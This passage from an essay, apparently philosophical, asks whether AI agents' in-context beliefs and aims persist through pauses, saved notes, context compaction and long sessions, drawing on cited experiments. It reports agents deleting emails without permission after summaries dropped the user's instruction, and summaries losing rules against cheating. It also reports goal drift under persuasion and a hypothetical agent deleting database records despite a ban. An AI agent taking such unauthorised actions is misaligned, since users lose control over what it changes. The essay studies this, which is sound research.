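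A larger window also doesn't carry anything into the next conversation. When the engineer closes her session and opens a new one, the new agent's access to Monday's instruction is the same whether the old window held two thousand tokens or two million. Developers could postpone this loss by keeping sessions open indefinitely. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* report, OpenAI has tested a mode in which its coding agent, Codex, keeps working until someone puts it "to sleep". But the agent would also create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions, so it would depend on more than a single long window.

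### Pauses, summaries and notes

When a user leaves a chat for the night, the model usually does no work on her conversation until she writes again. She might compare this to sleep, but it is more like being cooled for surgery on the aorta, because a sleeper's brain goes on processing the day's memories, whereas a pause leaves the text exactly as it was. Tenten, a technology company, describes automated Codex threads that keep their context and wake over days or weeks. An in-context state in such a thread could easily survive a dozen pauses, but surviving a dozen nights in a human brain is a much harder test.

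Sleep also affects the whole person, whereas a pause in one conversation doesn't pause the model, which is usually answering other people at the same time.

Compaction is more like forgetting, because it can remove a state while the session goes on. Vaughan lists variable names, software design decisions, unfixed bugs and remaining steps among the things that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max keeps in its summaries. A ban on altering a database is not clearly any of these. If the agent compacts its context window on Tuesday night and the summary omits the ban, it may delete the duplicate records on Wednesday without any sign that it is breaking an instruction. Before the compaction, its aim of leaving the database alone was as real as the waiter's belief about the nut allergy before the tray crashed.

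Compaction differs from forgetting in several ways. It happens all at once, whereas people forget gradually and unevenly. A prompt often brings back what a person seemed to have forgotten, but no prompt can restore what the summary left out if the system has discarded the original text. The engineer may be able to read the summary and check whether it includes the ban, which she could never do with a colleague's memory. The summary can also alter a state without removing it. If "do not alter the customer database" becomes "be careful with the customer database", the agent may hesitate on Wednesday but still delete the records.

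Saved notes can carry information past the end of a session. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, describes scientific work in which Claude kept a file recording what it had finished and which methods had failed. In a new session, Claude could read that one method had proved "too stiff" for the problem and go straight to its replacement. Owen's *Codex Goal Mode & Remote Computer Use* describes a similar feature that lets a user give Codex a goal that survives breaks between sessions. If the engineer's agent had saved the ban in a file that it read at the start of every later session, the ban would no longer be confined to the session in which she gave it.

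A session restarted from notes is more like Otto with his notebook than like a person waking up, because people don't usually need to read about their lives each morning before they can act on what they know. But Otto has only one notebook and one life, while the engineer can start five sessions from the same file at once. If only one of them then receives the news that she has lifted the ban, the other four will keep following it. A different company's model could also read the file and follow the ban, even though she had never used that model before.

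### The end of the session

A critic might say that what matters is whether a state survives the end of a session, not how long it lasts. When a person forms a belief, she can draw on it in any later situation, along with her other beliefs. She may learn in a meeting that a colleague is ill and use this when she plans a holiday. An in-context state isn't available in later sessions unless something saves it. An agent could observe the ban for ten years in one session, and a new session would still start without it. On this view, the ten-year state is no closer to being a standing one than the eight-minute state.

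This objection is better than one based on duration because it doesn't require an arbitrary minimum time, and it explains why even a very large context window doesn't seem to give a model the kind of memory a person has. It also fits the idea that storing a belief makes it available for later use.

The objection is strongest if the model itself is supposed to have the state. On Monday afternoon a second engineer, who has given no such instruction, might open another session with the same model and ask it to tidy the customer records. The model would then be deleting duplicates in one session while it would refuse to delete them in the other. Saying without qualification that the model aims to leave the database alone would be misleading, because the aim is present in only one of the two simultaneous sessions. The statement would be just as misleading if both sessions went on forever, so the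 end of a session does not cause the problem.

We can instead attribute the aim to the agent in the first session. That agent is ready to obey the ban in any situation it meets, and it ceases to exist when the session ends. People's beliefs also end when their lives do. A woman in a hospice learns at breakfast that her brother is coming at four, talks about other things all morning, and dies at noon. She had a standing belief about his visit, though she did not live long enough to use it.

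The critic could answer that her death was a misfortune, whereas sessions end by design, as the engineer's did. But some ordinary states also end by design. Someone whose visitor's pass expires at midnight has permission all afternoon to enter the building, even while she is in the café across the road. The planned expiry doesn't limit her permission to the moments when she uses it.

The session boundary limits what an in-context state can explain. The agent's aim explains what it did about the newsletter on Wednesday, but not what the model does in a new session the following Monday. If the new agent also leaves the database alone, the explanation must be its training, a saved note or a new instruction. To be sure that it will leave the database alone, the engineer has to repeat her instruction.

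## How well a model's states hold as a session grows

By Wednesday afternoon, the agent's context may contain half a million tokens of code and test results after the engineer's ban on altering the customer database. The agent can still read the ban, but it may no longer affect what the agent does.

### Before and after ten rounds of argument

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after a task that added text to their context windows. In some tests, the task was a ten-round discussion with a model from another family about moral dilemmas, or about requests that one of them would answer and the other would refuse as unsafe. In other tests, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research, and the questions came from surveys on subjects such as gun control.

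When Geng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose between two opposing statements before and after debates, its stated belief reversed in 54.7 per cent of cases. They also asked how strongly it agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its answers moved an average of 29.2 points away from the side it had started on. An answer can move about that far without changing sides, for example from 80 to 51. Grok 4 changed sides in 27.2 per cent of cases after reading political texts. Some reversals may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question even with nothing in between.

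The models' actions changed as well as their statements. Each model had to choose an action that implied a view, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism, and another model judged which view the action reflected. GPT-5's actions changed sides in 40.6 per cent of cases after debates, and Grok 4's in 23.3 per cent after reading. Statements and actions did not always change together. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 24.9 per cent of its statements and 40 per cent of its actions. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

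These percentages describe models that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI released in 2025, and beliefs that the models had before the conversation began. When GPT-5 changed sides, an in-context belief replaced one from its training. The result is therefore evidence of how well a trained belief resists argument, but it is little evidence of whether an in-context belief meets any of the four requirements. The discussion stayed on the subject of the question, so the new belief may have been in use the whole time, like the number that Molaison kept in mind by working on it. Geng and colleagues asked their question immediately afterwards, and they leave open how long such shifts last.

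### One belief behind sixteen answers

Asking whether a model's belief lasts makes sense only if there is one belief behind its various answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 responses to each case. Three were probability estimates, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

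They then assumed that a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses. It represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to this:

odds of "yes" = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of the threshold)^β

The threshold is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β measures how closely its decisions follow its belief. Suppose the threshold is one third (odds of 0.5) and *z* is 0.6 (odds of 1.5). The ratio of the second odds to the first is 3. If β is 1, the odds of "yes" are 3 to 1, so the model orders the test 75 per cent of the time. If β is 5, the odds are 243 to 1, so it nearly always orders the test.

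Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The best models could also report their beliefs well. One stated probability predicted the other responses over 90 per cent as well as *z* inferred from all the available ones. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, but not necessarily of early ones.

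They also described the same decision, with the same threshold, in different words. A model might have to order a test if the chance of disease is above one third, if missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or if it would accept a bet at two to one. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

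In another experiment, two models each began several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then estimated a probability several times from each. About half of the variation in their estimates depended on which line of reasoning came before. A model's earlier writing therefore guided its later answers, and two copies of one model could come to believe different things. But no unrelated work came between the reasoning and the estimates. These experiments support the view that capable models have beliefs at a given moment, though they don't test any of the four requirements.

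### Keeping a goal under pressure

Tests of goals have covered longer stretches. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instruction might tell an agent to maximise profits. The agent then received news stories and emails from colleagues that encouraged it to reduce carbon emissions instead, but none directly told it to change its goal. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 per cent with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

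When the instruction only stated the goal of profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted less when the instruction also described profit as their "one and only goal". With that wording, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 rounds of trading. Menon and colleagues had made the opening instruction more explicit, but GPT-4o mini, an older model, still drifted under it, so the wording doesn't explain the whole improvement.

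An agent that consults its goal in every round is using it throughout, so this test bears on the duration requirement and not on the episode requirement. A second test comes closer to the episode requirement. The agent's main goal is profit, but it is instructed to minimise emissions until it passes a certain threshold and then return to profit without a reminder. In Menon and colleagues' version, the first phase lasted 16 or 32 rounds. The newer models consistently noticed when to switch, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 did not always pursue profit well afterwards. The profit goal was mostly out of use during the first phase, but it may not have been completely idle, because the agent had to keep checking whether it was time to return to it.

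The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds, then gave another model the same instruction and put the record of GPT-4o mini's trades in its context window. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to the stated goal.

A goal can also last too long. In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds, after which the researchers rewrote the opening instruction to make emissions the goal. The old instruction was gone from the context window, but the record of the model's trades remained. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have rebuilt the goal from that record, but even then, the in-context aim outlasted the instruction that had produced it.

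The record for Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers only about a tenth of a million-token window. There are two reasons to expect more trouble further in. Models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, and *Governance Decay* (2026) cites evidence that rules about what not to do weaken as conversations get longer.

### What a summary leaves out

Compaction is a more abrupt threat because it can remove an instruction from the window. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. They ran 100 sessions, each of which filled up to 100,000 tokens before compaction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

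The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction and in two of the 25 that kept it. In the other 47 sessions that lost it, the agent still did what the user wanted, so good behaviour alone is weak evidence that an agent still has an aim. Even when the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

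Wang and colleagues then placed 15 such instructions in records of chats, tool use and online research, mostly of about the same length. Summaries of these records kept the instructions only 17 per cent of the time on average. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small. Results improved when a second model collected the user's standing instructions in a separate list and added it to the summary. The list contained over 90 per cent of the instructions, and models then followed them in at least 93 per cent of tests.

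Larger models lose less when they summarize a session, but they differ greatly from one another. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The losses grew over repeated summaries because each new summary drew on the last. Across the models, about 0.9 rules were missing after the first summary and 1.9 after the tenth.

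The agents' task scores mostly stayed the same. An agent that has forgotten what it was building can look at its files, but the rules against cheating were only in the context window. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. Overall, summaries kept 81 per cent of what users had asked for, but they lost 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6 per cent of feature requests. The engineer's ban on altering the database is an instruction about what to leave alone.

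These results mainly concern the duration requirement. An aim lost in a summary on Tuesday night did not last until Wednesday, but it may have survived dozens of changes of subject before then. The sessions in which the agent left the emails alone for 100,000 tokens are some evidence that an early instruction can remain effective until compaction, but the evidence would be stronger if we knew how often the agent would have deleted emails without that instruction.

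### Losing, revising and being swayed

Some philosophers doubt that models have stable states at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard shifts in a model's answers from prompt to prompt as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because these shifts make it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal.

They suggest two replies. The first is that each session may produce a different agent, one with the goal of winning at chess and another with the goal of writing a poem. This would explain differences between sessions, but not why a model contradicts itself within one. The second is that a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it doesn't always say what it believes.

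Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, go further and claim that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals. In one experiment, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. They interpret this as a real change of belief. But when a prompt cast Gemini as a character in an implausible story, such as a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it call itself Gemini again. A few words at the start of a session can therefore change what a model believes or only give it a role, and its answers may look the same in both cases.

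The comparison with people has less support. Smith and colleagues ran their experiments on models, and Smolin and Wilder point out that people also give contradictory answers when someone rewords a question. Neither team tested people and models on the same problems, so the size of any difference is unknown.

"Unstable" can also describe different events. Suppose the engineer's agent stops following the ban on altering the database. If a summary has left out the ban, the agent has *lost* its aim. If the engineer has written that the client now wants the duplicates removed, the agent has *revised* its aim for a good reason. But if the agent refuses to "delete duplicate customers" and then agrees to "tidy the customer list" by deleting them, irrelevant wording has *swayed* it.

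Only losing a state counts directly against persistence, and revising one can even be a sign of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. A model that could not change its mind in ten rounds of good argument would have trouble meeting that condition. Being swayed by wording is more damaging because, like the two dates for the bridge, it suggests that the model had no single state even at one moment.

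It is sometimes hard to tell which of these an experiment has found. GPT-5 reversed its stated beliefs most often, in 72.7 per cent of cases, when the other model supplied relevant information, which might be a response to reasons. But it also reversed them in 64.4 per cent of cases when the other model appealed to the views of high-status people. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences in political texts that were most relevant to a question. With 200 of them hidden from conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed sides in 90 per cent of a small set of cases. It can't have been responding to the hidden sentences, though the rest of a long book may give more general reasons for a conservative view. The models that copied GPT-4o mini's bad trades are a clearer case of being swayed, since a predecessor's mistakes are no reason to abandon a goal.

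The objection is now much weaker for short problems, where Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models mostly ignored differences in wording. It remains serious for long records of earlier behaviour, at least for the models that Menon and colleagues tested.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model's dispositional representations are in its weights, while its response to a prompt is occurrent. If so, nothing a model learns during a session could be a standing belief. But the model could leave the news about Lisbon unused while proofreading and still use it when giving advice about coats, as it would a standing belief, without any change to its weights.

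### A direct test

An experimenter could test this by giving a model a belief, then some unrelated work, and then checking whether the belief guides an action. The Petersons' experiment with consonants had a similar design, with participants counting backwards in between.

Suppose an agent working for a warehouse reads that the north gate closes at four on Fridays, which it could not have known from its training. It then translates part of a safety manual. Finally, the experimenter asks it to book a Friday delivery to the north gate, with slots free at three and five.

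The agent might choose three o'clock by luck, so the experimenter should also run copies of the session without the notice about the gate. She should run others in which the notice comes immediately before the booking, to see how well the agent does when it has no need to remember. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, and a confusing booking form would lower this second score too. Wang and colleagues use a formula that takes both comparisons into account:

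retention = (score after the gap − score without the notice) ÷ (score with the notice just before − score without the notice)

Suppose the agent chooses three o'clock in 50 per cent of sessions without the notice, 95 per cent with the notice just before the choice, and 77 per cent after the gap. The notice raises the rate by 45 percentage points when it comes just before the choice and by 27 after the gap, so retention is 27 ÷ 45, or 0.6, which means the notice has kept 60 per cent of its influence.

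Different gaps would test different requirements:

| Between the notice and the booking | Requirement it bears on |
|---|---|
| 1,000, 100,000 or 900,000 tokens of translation | Duration, measured by the amount of work |
| Translation that comes out the same with or without the notice | Episode, because the belief about the gate was idle |
| A change of subject from the gate to the manual | Attention |
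| A pause overnight, with no new text | Sleep, in so far as a pause resembles it, and duration measured in hours |

The experimenter could repeat the longer gaps with and without compaction, to distinguish information the model stops using from information a summary removes. She could also test whether the agent responds to relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones. If a second notice says that the gate now stays open until six, the agent should no longer avoid the five o'clock slot. Its choice should stay the same if an email says only that the drivers call five o'clock "the sunset run", or if she rewords the booking request.

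Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the text from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, but they were studying what summaries keep. Arike and colleagues made agents return to a goal after a gap, but the agents spent the gap trading stocks under the same instruction.

The experimenter should also ask some copies directly what time the gate closes, using different copies from the ones that make the booking, because the question would remind the agent of the notice. Suppose that after 900,000 tokens nearly all the copies asked answer "four o'clock", but half of the copies making the booking choose the five o'clock slot. A question can still bring out the information, but it no longer reliably guides what the agent does. On Schwitzgebel's account this might be a case of in-between believing. It would be the reverse of the case of Claparède's patient,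 who pulled her hand away from the pin but could not say what had happened.
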